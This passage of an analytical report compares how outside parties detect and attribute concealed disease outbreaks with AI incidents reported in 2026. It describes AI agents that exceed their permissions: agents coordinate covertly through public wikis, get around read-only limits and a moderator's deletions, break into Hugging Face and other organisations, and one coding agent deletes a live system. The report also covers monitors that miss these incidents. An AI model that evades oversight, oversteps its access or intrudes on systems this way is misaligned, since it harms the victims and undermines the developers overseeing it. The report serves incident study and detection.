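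Chan and colleagues (2010) measured how long it took to discover and announce 281 outbreaks that WHO had listed in its Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak (the first symptoms or medical visit) was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added outbreaks up to 2014, for a total of 347, and found medians of 20 and 32 days. Laboratory confirmation took a median of 36 days, so the public often heard of an outbreak before a laboratory had confirmed it.

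Over the whole period, the time to discovery fell by an average of 5.5 per cent a year and the time to public communication by only 2.5 per cent. Discovery was significantly faster after June 2007, when WHO's revised reporting rules took effect, but communication was not. The rules may not be the cause, because the improvement in discovery was largest when the researchers split the data in 2005, two years before the rules took effect. The number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year before the new rules to 0.75 a year afterwards.

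We cannot tell from these figures whether governments were concealing outbreaks or honestly checking them, though the way delays varied with the type of government hints at withholding. In the most democratic quarter of the scale, the medians were 17 days to discovery and 23 to communication. Countries in the least democratic quarter discovered outbreaks sooner but announced them later, with medians of 10 and 32.5 days. But the uncertainty is wide, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across the four groups.

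The medians also describe only outbreaks that WHO eventually heard about and listed, so any that a government hid successfully are missing. Both studies excluded outbreaks caused by contaminated food or laboratory accidents, so they would have left out one like that in Sverdlovsk whichever of the two explanations the researchers believed.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin or, more rarely, by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on infected meat.

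The explanation had true facts behind it. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before 1917, and sheep and cows were dying of it that spring in villages south of the city. Health officials put up posters warning people about uninspected meat and burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Someone who saw all this had good reason to believe the explanation.

Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials blamed a military laboratory in the city, which raised the question of whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet medical and veterinary journals answered with articles about the meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented 96 cases at meetings in the United States and said that 79 had affected the gut and 17 the skin. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some of his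 colleagues took part and thought the physicians' account was plausible but needed more evidence, as Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

The meat explanation began to lose credibility when Soviet politics changed. From 1990, the Russian press interviewed local doctors who doubted it. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, ordered an inquiry as Russia's president in late 1991. In May 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". But the head of a committee that Yeltsin had created then expressed doubt that the infection came from the military site.

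Meselson's team went to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence:

- an official list of 68 people who had died, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families;
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their relatives;
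- names and dates on gravestones in the part of a cemetery reserved for anthrax victims;
- pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, along with various hospital lists.

The autopsies could show how the victims were infected, because inhaled anthrax damages different parts of the body from anthrax in food. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported the pathologists' evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. It was still not known where they had been at the time.

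The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients and marked where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these locations, 57 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. The six villages where animals died lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

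Five patients helped to fix the date. They neither lived nor worked in the area but had attended army reserve classes that began in the neighbouring compound on Monday 2 April. The first person fell ill on 4 April. That left only a few days on which the wind could have carried spores down the strip. Records from the city's airport showed that, of those days, it had blown in the right direction only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. Such winds made up fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month.

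A critic objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close by. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it thins. In their model, the dose along the cloud's centre fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only 4. They could not explain why no victim was younger than 24. Contaminated meat is still far harder to believe than a leak as the cause, because the meat would have had to reach people along one straight line downwind of the laboratory. The amount of anthrax that escaped may have been between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

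The map did not show who had known about the leak, or when. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what had caused it or what the facility had been doing. Officials there said in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and that the mistake was noticed shortly afterwards. If he is right, people at the facility knew about a possible leak before the first patients reached hospital. But his is only one account, and Western inspectors had still not visited the site when Frontline published it. Infection Control Today reports that scientists later recovered the anthrax genome from autopsy specimens, which could identify the strain but not what the staff had known about the filter.

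The denial led to years of suspicion and diplomatic argument. The Russian government paid the victims' families after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The origin of COVID-19

The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak eventually became clear, but the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. The first known cases were in Wuhan in late 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, within weeks of the first reports. The genome has not settled whether the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market, or escaped during research at a Wuhan laboratory.

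WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin for the COVID-19 virus, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not provided genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at its laboratories. The CIA, previously undecided, said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, though it had low confidence in this judgment. China denies that the virus came from a laboratory.

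Missing records do not show that there was an accident, since a government might refuse access because it has something to hide or because it resents foreign inspection. Outsiders learn equally little either way. A state that cannot stop the world from noticing an event can therefore still control whether the world can explain it.

### Which links hold

The four steps that an outsider must complete are not equally difficult for the two hazards.

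| Step | Radiation release | Disease outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Strong for any large airborne release, usually within days | Strong once enough people fall ill or travel, but it often takes weeks |
| Tracing | Strong for the region, weaker for the plant if its owner refuses access | Strong for the place of the first known cases, weak for the original source |
| Classifying | Strong, because isotopes distinguish a reactor from reprocessing and civilian fuel from military | Strong for the disease, weak for whether it began naturally or by accident |
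| Showing knowledge | Weak without insiders or internal records | Weak without insiders or internal records |

The contrast with AI is therefore overstated for the last step, finding out what the state knew. At both Sverdlovsk and Mayak, the state controlled the records that might have shown this.

The same cases also count against that view. Stations across Europe had detected the ruthenium, so the IAEA was asking governments about it five days after the first alert. Russia then had to offer explanations, and scientists could test each one against measurements that Russia did not control. The Soviet Union likewise had to account for 66 deaths, and its account included a claim about meat that autopsy evidence could contradict. When an event leaves no trace outside the organisation responsible, outsiders don't know to ask about it, so the organisation doesn't have to give an explanation that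 they could check.

Sverdlovsk and the ruthenium cloud are also well known partly because the denials lasted. Like the published AI incidents, they therefore cannot show how often staying silent keeps an incident hidden.

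## Who notices an AI incident first

Whether an outsider can notice an AI incident depends mostly on how far it spreads. An incident can stay inside the developer's network, reach someone else's computer, or cause harm that people notice without reading computer records.

### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can see almost nothing of an incident inside the developer's network. On 12 May 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training left a note for other agents on an internal server, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. More notes followed, and by 4 July the agents had overloaded the server until it stopped working. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed such messages and some forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the agents were communicating. OpenAI told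 the maker of the server's software about a flaw in it, but a supplier can receive such a report without learning that AI agents were involved.

On 5 August, 85 days after the first note, the public learned how the incident had begun, when OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI was explaining how that had happened. Without the break-in, outsiders would have had no reason to ask about a server that failed in July.

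Independent testers are a partial exception, because they run the model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

When an agent reaches someone else's system, the owner may have a record of every login, request and command, but a person or program still has to pick out the agent's actions. Outsiders can search that record only if the owner publishes it, as wikis do with their edit histories. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki, built by a high-school teacher, that agents edited close to 30 times between May and July. Researchers identified the activity in September, more than three months after the earliest edits.

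People quickly notice visible harm, such as a service failure, but may not realise that AI caused it. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug but decided to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours. Customers could see the outage, but from outside it would have looked like any other.

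### The Hugging Face intrusion

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted until Monday 13 July. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company then tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

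Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any, but did not suggest that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

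The day Hugging Face noticed the attack is uncertain. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", presumably Monday at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday. Both could be right if the software raised a signal on Saturday and nobody read it until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which would fit that explanation.

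OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, according to Forlini, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (The software developer Willison gives the date as 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.) An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which were still breaking into parts of the company's network. The next day, Willison writes, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

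Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI, the developer. But the 19 July alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI might well have found the intrusion even if Hugging Face had missed it, and would then have been the only party that knew.

Before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, they had entered a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal on 9 July. On 28 July OpenAI announced that its review had found four accounts on four other services that its models had used during the incident. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not named any of the four.

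### What developers found when they looked

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to check its own records. On Thursday 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, from the testing firm Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake.

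Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dated the oldest of these incidents to April. The company notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The contrast with Hugging Face probably has two causes. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude at a time. Claude also got in by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. An organisation with weak passwords is unlikely to watch its records closely, so victims may be least likely to notice the easiest break-ins.

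An outsider can notice one effect of an incident and miss the rest. In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. The removal did not reveal that the package came from an AI model in a test, or that Claude had used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. PyPI's team heard about the incident from Anthropic.

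Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August, while collecting records for METR, among test runs that the search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Although the company had been looking for this kind of event and had all the records, its first published account dated the problem about three months too late.

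Irregular also tested Google's Gemini model in May. Google learned of Gemini's three intrusions in late July, possibly because Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own findings on 27 July. Google then waited nearly two months to tell the public, as Fischer and Presta point out. By then at least one outsider, *The Wall Street Journal*, knew enough to ask about it.

Regulators did not find these incidents themselves either. European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before going public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The attack in OpenAI's case was already public, so all the Commission can have learned from the company is who was responsible.

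### How long it took

The table shows days since the start of each incident. Where only the month is public, it gives a range from the shortest possible interval to the longest.

| Case (2026) | Start | Who noticed first | Days until noticed | Days until the developer told the affected party | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 0–2 | 9 | 5 (OpenAI's role: 10) |
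| Claude, oldest of the first three | April | Anthropic | 85–114 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Claude, fourth incident | January | Anthropic | 182–242 | Unknown | At least 213 |
| Gemini | May | Google or Irregular | About 50–91 | Unknown | 93–152 |
| German wiki | Unknown | Apparently OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (public in early September) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | At most 54 | 83 | At most 96 |

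The Medicare figure in the last column counts up to 23 September, the date of a press report that Fischer and Presta cite. The fourth Claude incident became public in September or later, because the post that disclosed it mentions an earlier post of 31 August. In the German wiki case, the researchers who found the agents initially published dates for the activity, but Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Nolan that later finds pointed to activity both before and after those dates.

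Hugging Face was the only affected party that clearly noticed first. In the Claude, Gemini and Medicare cases, the organisations whose systems the agents had entered apparently knew nothing until somebody told them weeks or months later. A developer that found such an incident in its logs and considered saying nothing could reasonably expect the victim to remain unaware.

Much of the delay came before either the developer or the affected organisations knew about the incidents. Anthropic didn't notice the oldest incident for about three months, then took three days to notify the organisations in its first three cases. This supports the view that incidents are often reported late because they are discovered late. Faster reporting rules alone would have saved only a few days in that case.

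Most of the dates come from the developers. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed the time between breach and detection at OpenAI among the facts the public still lacked. OpenAI voluntarily published the dates in August. Hugging Face could have contradicted a false date for the attack on its servers, but no outsider could have contradicted a false date for the notes on OpenAI's internal server.

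### Incidents that nobody has found

All six cases involve systems outside the developer's network, and none caused harm visible to the general public. The table does not include incidents that never left a developer's network, or any that a developer found and kept quiet.

The intervals above probably also understate how long a typical incident goes unnoticed, because a table compiled in 2026 cannot include an incident from January 2026 that takes two years to come to light.

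The cases were also not discovered independently. OpenAI's admission followed Hugging Face's alarm, and led to Anthropic's review and perhaps to Google's discovery. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in after widening a review of its own past runs beyond the Hugging Face attack. One alarm at one well-equipped company may have led to the discovery of most of the incidents in the table. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring that July, several of these incidents might still be unknown.

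Biologists have a method for counting what they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and check how many fish in a second catch carry marks. In principle, researchers could use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many websites stray agents have used. Suppose one group finds n₁ sites, another finds n₂, and m sites appear on both lists. If the groups searched independently, the share of the second list that is also on the first (m/n₂) should be about the same as the share of all N sites that the first group found (n₁/N). Rearranging gives:

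**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

The formula can fail because it assumes that the two groups search independently. Suppose there are 60 sites. Two independent groups that find 20 and 15 of them would have about 5 in common, and the formula correctly gives 60. But if both groups search for the same well-known phrases, they will tend to find the same easy sites. If they have 10 in common, the estimate drops to 30.

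The estimate can also be too high. Searchers such as Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who started from the first report on the wiki, look for sites that nobody has announced yet. If they share only new finds, their reports overlap little or not at all, and the estimate grows without limit as the overlap, m, approaches zero.

A usable estimate would need at least two groups that search without seeing each other's results and publish complete lists, including sites that someone else has already announced. The groups would have to cover the same period and agree on what counts as one incident, since 30 edits to a wiki could count as one incident or 30. With a third list, statisticians could estimate some of the dependence between the groups.

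The formula can mislead when the searches aren't independent, and Anthropic's two searches weren't. The first found three incidents and the second found the same three plus one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean there are none left to find. But the same company ran both searches, it already knew about the January incident when it ran the second, and it relied on AI to search the transcripts both times. If the AI tends to overlook one kind of incident, both searches will miss it. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested some new monitoring programs on the old incidents. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Claude's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

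### Searching from outside

Open-source monitoring, or searching public material, doesn't depend on victims raising the alarm or developers being honest. Bollinger and colleagues graded their 12 traces by how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal. They published in June 2026 and wrote that they could not validate their approach on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. The incidents that became public over the next few months offer a rough first test of the approach.

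| Trace | Feasibility | Value | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post in public | High | High | Exposed none of the six cases |
| Traffic between an agent and the servers where its model runs | Medium | High | Exposed none of the six cases |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | Agents reused an access key for FBI crime data that someone had left on GitHub |
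| Recurring habits, such as favourite sites and odd language | Medium | Medium | Led searchers from the German wiki to other sites |
| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Followed the victim's own disclosure |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Agents requested one page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times |

Posted conversations did not help because most known incidents arose in companies' own training and tests, where the public was not talking to the model. Habits of language were more useful, though the researchers gave them only a middling grade.

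Bollinger and colleagues had the most confidence in network traffic. An agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere has to contact the host at every step of its reasoning. A few cloud companies host the most capable models, and they could notice an agent running where it shouldn't. But when a developer tests its own model, the company hosting the model may also be the one with something to hide. Even when a separate cloud company hosts the model and can see the traffic, it is not one of the organisations now watching for AI dangers, so the researchers recommend arrangements for sharing data between the two.

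They also advised watching first for agents that exceed their role inside an institution that deployed them. They thought an agent that escapes and gathers resources was a more distant prospect, but one approaching fast. The agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face less than three weeks after the paper appeared.

Incident databases can only record incidents that somebody has already reported. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents. Its entry on the attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

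So far, public searches have worked best where agents wrote something on a page that anyone could read. A search of wikis would not have found Claude in a company's database. These searches don't detect incidents in real time, which is a serious limit for anyone trying to stop an agent. The delay matters less for penalizing silence, because a developer that kept quiet in May can still face a penalty if somebody finds the edits in September. The evidence only has to last until someone looks. A wiki's edit history can remain public for years, but the owner of a private server may delete its access logs sooner.

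## Tracing an incident to a developer and a state

A wiki's edit history can show that agents wrote on the site without showing whose agents they were. To blame somebody, an outsider has to get from the traces to a system (a model and the software that runs it), then from the system to its operator, and, where a government may be responsible, from the operator to a state. P(traced) in the formula for the cost of silence is therefore a product of its own:

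**P(traced) = P(system found) × P(operator found) × P(state found)**

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, and the last is not needed if outsiders only want to hold a developer responsible. An investigator can sometimes skip a step, for example when an insider names the company. A victim with good records can still fail at the first step. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July attack but could not name the model until OpenAI came forward.

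### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old and had only about ten edits in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wrote about the site in their 4 September 2026 report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

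*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) sets out the report's timeline. Agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the pages on 2 June and deleted them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Gulf News reports the researchers' estimate that the agents created roughly 400 pages a day in this period while the moderator removed about 100. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

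The agents seem to have been answering research questions under time pressure and leaving one another the answers. The researchers think OpenAI had allowed the agents to read web pages but not to post anything. Some old wikis save an edit when a visitor opens a specially written address, so an agent that could only open pages could still edit these wikis. In their search, the researchers asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of software accept edits this way, and its answers included the wiki software that DseWiki appears to run on.

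The moderator had seen the agents' posts nearly three months before the researchers did, but had no reason to suspect AI agents. The posts looked like spam, so asking a developer to explain them would not have seemed relevant.

### What each clue proves

Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that about half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names don't prove a link, because anyone can type one and a model can be wrong about its maker. Models trained on text from ChatGPT, for example, have introduced themselves as ChatGPT. But a prank seems unlikely, because a prankster would have had to post thousands of messages on DseWiki, which almost nobody was reading, and hope that somebody came across them months later.

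The researchers traced 98.5 per cent of the suspected agent edits to Microsoft Azure addresses, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The addresses alone show only that the agents were probably running in a rented data centre.

The researchers also found requests from ChatGPT-User, the tool ChatGPT uses to open web pages. According to OpenAI's documentation, the tool visits a page when a user asks ChatGPT a question and does not crawl the web automatically. A genuine request therefore shows that somebody, or some agent, used ChatGPT to open the page, but it could have been any of ChatGPT's users.

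Visits from OpenAI's own network addresses are better evidence. A computer can put a false return address on a request, but the reply then goes to the real owner of that address, so the sender cannot normally complete a connection. The visits therefore came from machines on OpenAI's network, though these may have been acting for a customer. OpenAI warns companies that its addresses identify its network, "not a specific user or workspace". A visit from an address missing from OpenAI's published lists could still have come from OpenAI. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum headed *unpublished IP addresses*, a user called msandersfresha listed seven addresses outside the published ranges that were connecting to a chat app.

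Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after the visits, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. But noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* says that the main activity ended on 22 June and that 33 OpenAI addresses appeared on 26 June. If those dates are right, the 33 visits cannot have prompted the shutdown, although earlier ones might have. The 33 visits still came more than two months before the report, so a news story did not prompt them.

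The agents' behaviour was stronger evidence that they were AI than of which developer had made them. They worked faster than people can and concentrated on the kind of technical questions companies use to test models. OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face had described agents building message boards and calling themselves a "swarm", and some of the wiki's agents used that word too. But other developers' models also build message boards. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board.

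The clues are much stronger together. For each one, an investigator can ask how many times likelier it would be if OpenAI ran the agents than if somebody else did. If the clues are independent of one another, these ratios multiply:

**odds after the clues = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄**

The figures below are invented, but they show why the answer depends on who else might be responsible.

| Clue | Ratio if the alternative is someone running another company's model | Ratio if the alternative is an outside company running an OpenAI model on Azure |
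|---|---|---|
| Names | 10 | 4 |
| Azure addresses | 4 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-User requests | 3 | 1 |
| Visits from OpenAI's addresses | 5 | 3 |
| All four | 600 | 12 |

If we start from even odds, the four clues make OpenAI 600 times more likely to be the source than an unrelated party with another model, but only 12 times more likely than one of OpenAI's own customers. They nearly settle which company's model it was but leave more doubt about who was running it. Both figures may be too high, because ChatGPT-User's requests come from OpenAI's network, so some visits could be counted twice, in both the third and fourth clues.

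When the report came out, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own. The company said Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report in advance. The researchers had public traces but not the agents' written reasoning. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that they made educated guesses on some points, including whether the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI then confirmed that they did. If OpenAI had blamed an unnamed customer, the researchers could not have disproved it from the public traces. That lie would have been risky, though, because Reuters had already spoken to people who knew about the incident.

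### How many posts and how many agents

Seetharaman and Satter wrote that the researchers had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages there. eSecurity Planet's breakdown of the researchers' figures explains most of the difference. The researchers identified about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki. "More than 15,000" is therefore a cautious count for DseWiki alone, and Ars Technica seems to have attributed the total for all the sites to that wiki. The 17,000 edits include the 13,000 made in the busiest week.

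Nobody outside OpenAI knows the number of agents. The posts carried 3,700 different names, which a repost of Ars Technica's summary turned into "3,700 internal agents". The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because one agent can use several names and two agents can pick the same one.

The reported duration depends on whether the burst in July is counted. Ars Technica gives six weeks, which is exactly the time from the first test edit on 11 May to the halt on 22 June. Including the July burst makes it a little over seven weeks, which Nolan rounds to two months.

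The OECD's incident monitor publishes AI-written summaries, some of which contain errors. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the takeover to spring 2024, and a second, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates it to May 2023. An investigator who trusted either would ask for server logs from the wrong year. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), treats the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, though OpenAI says the two were unrelated. Nolan reports that the researchers also believe a separate group of agents was at work on the wikis.

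### Other sites and forged posts

*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) describes three main ways investigators linked more sites to the same agents after the report came out. They looked for identical strings of data posted at about the same time, similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten.

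A match of this kind links a new site to the wiki, and to OpenAI only through the wiki. OpenAI's confirmation has made the wiki's link to OpenAI nearly certain, so the new site's link to the wiki is now the weaker one. Another company's agents might have been working on the same public statistics, or an agent outside the original group might have read DseWiki and copied a string from it. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

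Fake posts appeared after the report was published. The researchers had released their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database, which is as useful for imitating an agent as for finding one. Since 4 September, investigators can no longer rule out pranks by arguing that the site has no audience. They need proof that a post is older than the report, such as a date set by the site's server or a copy in an independent web archive.

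The site owners may be able to settle some of these questions. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. If he kept the access logs, he could check whether the same IP addresses had written to all six. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

Transluce, the research group that moved the earliest known date for this kind of agent activity back to March, was more cautious and declined to attribute similar activity it found on a cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic's agents and OpenAI's both leave notes for one another in public places, so similar behaviour is a poor reason to accuse either company.

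### Models that anyone can run

OpenAI could settle the question of the German wiki because it had run the agents and had records of them. Even when a customer runs an agent on a company's servers, the company can usually connect the requests to an account and a payment. An investigator who has identified the model therefore knows which company to ask.

With an open-weight model, the same discovery may not help trace the incident any further, because people can download and run the model without creating an account or sending the developer any data. Hugging Face used such a model to analyse the July attack, and the model's developer would have had no way of seeing that work. A developer can't see an attacker's use either, so it can honestly reply that it has no logs and does not know who is running its model.

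Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investigator has a 0.8 chance of identifying the model. If it runs only on its developer's servers and the developer cooperates, the chance of then finding the operator might be 0.9, which gives 0.72 for both steps. If thousands of people have copies, the chance of finding the operator might be 0.1, which gives 0.08 for both steps. Identifying the model may also be harder in that case, because anyone with the parameters can train it further and change the language patterns that would identify it.

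Other records may survive. A large model needs expensive processors, so an operator may have rented them from a cloud company that keeps billing records. The agent's requests also come from some network address. But an operator with its own processors, which a state could easily afford, would leave no such billing records, and it could hide its address by routing its traffic through other people's networks.

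This makes silence safest for operators who are neither developers nor a developer's customers. It also gives the developer of an open-weight model another possible denial. If one of its own tests goes wrong, it can suggest that someone else was running a copy.

### From an operator to a state

Scholars of computer intrusions call tracing "attribution". Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution means reducing uncertainty, and is not a technical problem that either can or can't be solved. They divide the work into three levels. Technical investigators ask how the intruders got in, operational analysts ask what the intruders did and what that implies about them, and strategic analysts ask who was responsible and why. How far a government pursues attribution depends on the political stakes.

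P(state found) therefore varies from incident to incident. Several intelligence services would investigate an agent in a power grid, but probably none would investigate 30 edits to a school chemistry wiki. A state that keeps quiet about a small incident runs less risk of being found, since nobody with the necessary resources will be looking.

When a known company runs an agent, the company's country is easy to identify. OpenAI is American, but that does not make the American government responsible for the German wiki. Under the usual rules of international law, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, chiefly when the state directed or controlled that conduct. A government that used a company as a front could cite the same distinction between company and state in its defence.

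When an AI agent carries out an act, it is harder to prove that someone directed it, because the person who set the goal may be several steps removed from what the agent does. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) discusses this problem on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that a human hacker easily manipulated. It cites Esteban Ponce de León, of the research group DFR Lab, who worries that people can program an agent and readers will then mistake its posts for autonomous behaviour. A state could exploit the same mistake by ordering an intrusion and then claiming that the agent had strayed from its instructions.

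Governments accused of a cyber operation often neither confess nor clearly deny it. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal examine why in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021). If a state admits the operation, its rival might feel forced to retaliate, but if it denies the operation convincingly, it loses the chance to look capable and determined. By refusing to comment, or by issuing a statement that only sounds like a denial, it can remain a suspect and avoid both problems. This reasoning fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. A government whose AI agent escaped by mistake has little to gain from looking responsible, although it may still prefer an ambiguous reply to admitting incompetence.

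A denial can also be useful when hardly anyone believes it. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that many covert operations were open secrets, and that states can benefit from this "implausible deniability". In early March 2014, for example, Vladimir Putin denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian. Few foreign governments believed him, but he did not acknowledge their role until mid-April, after Russia had annexed the territory.

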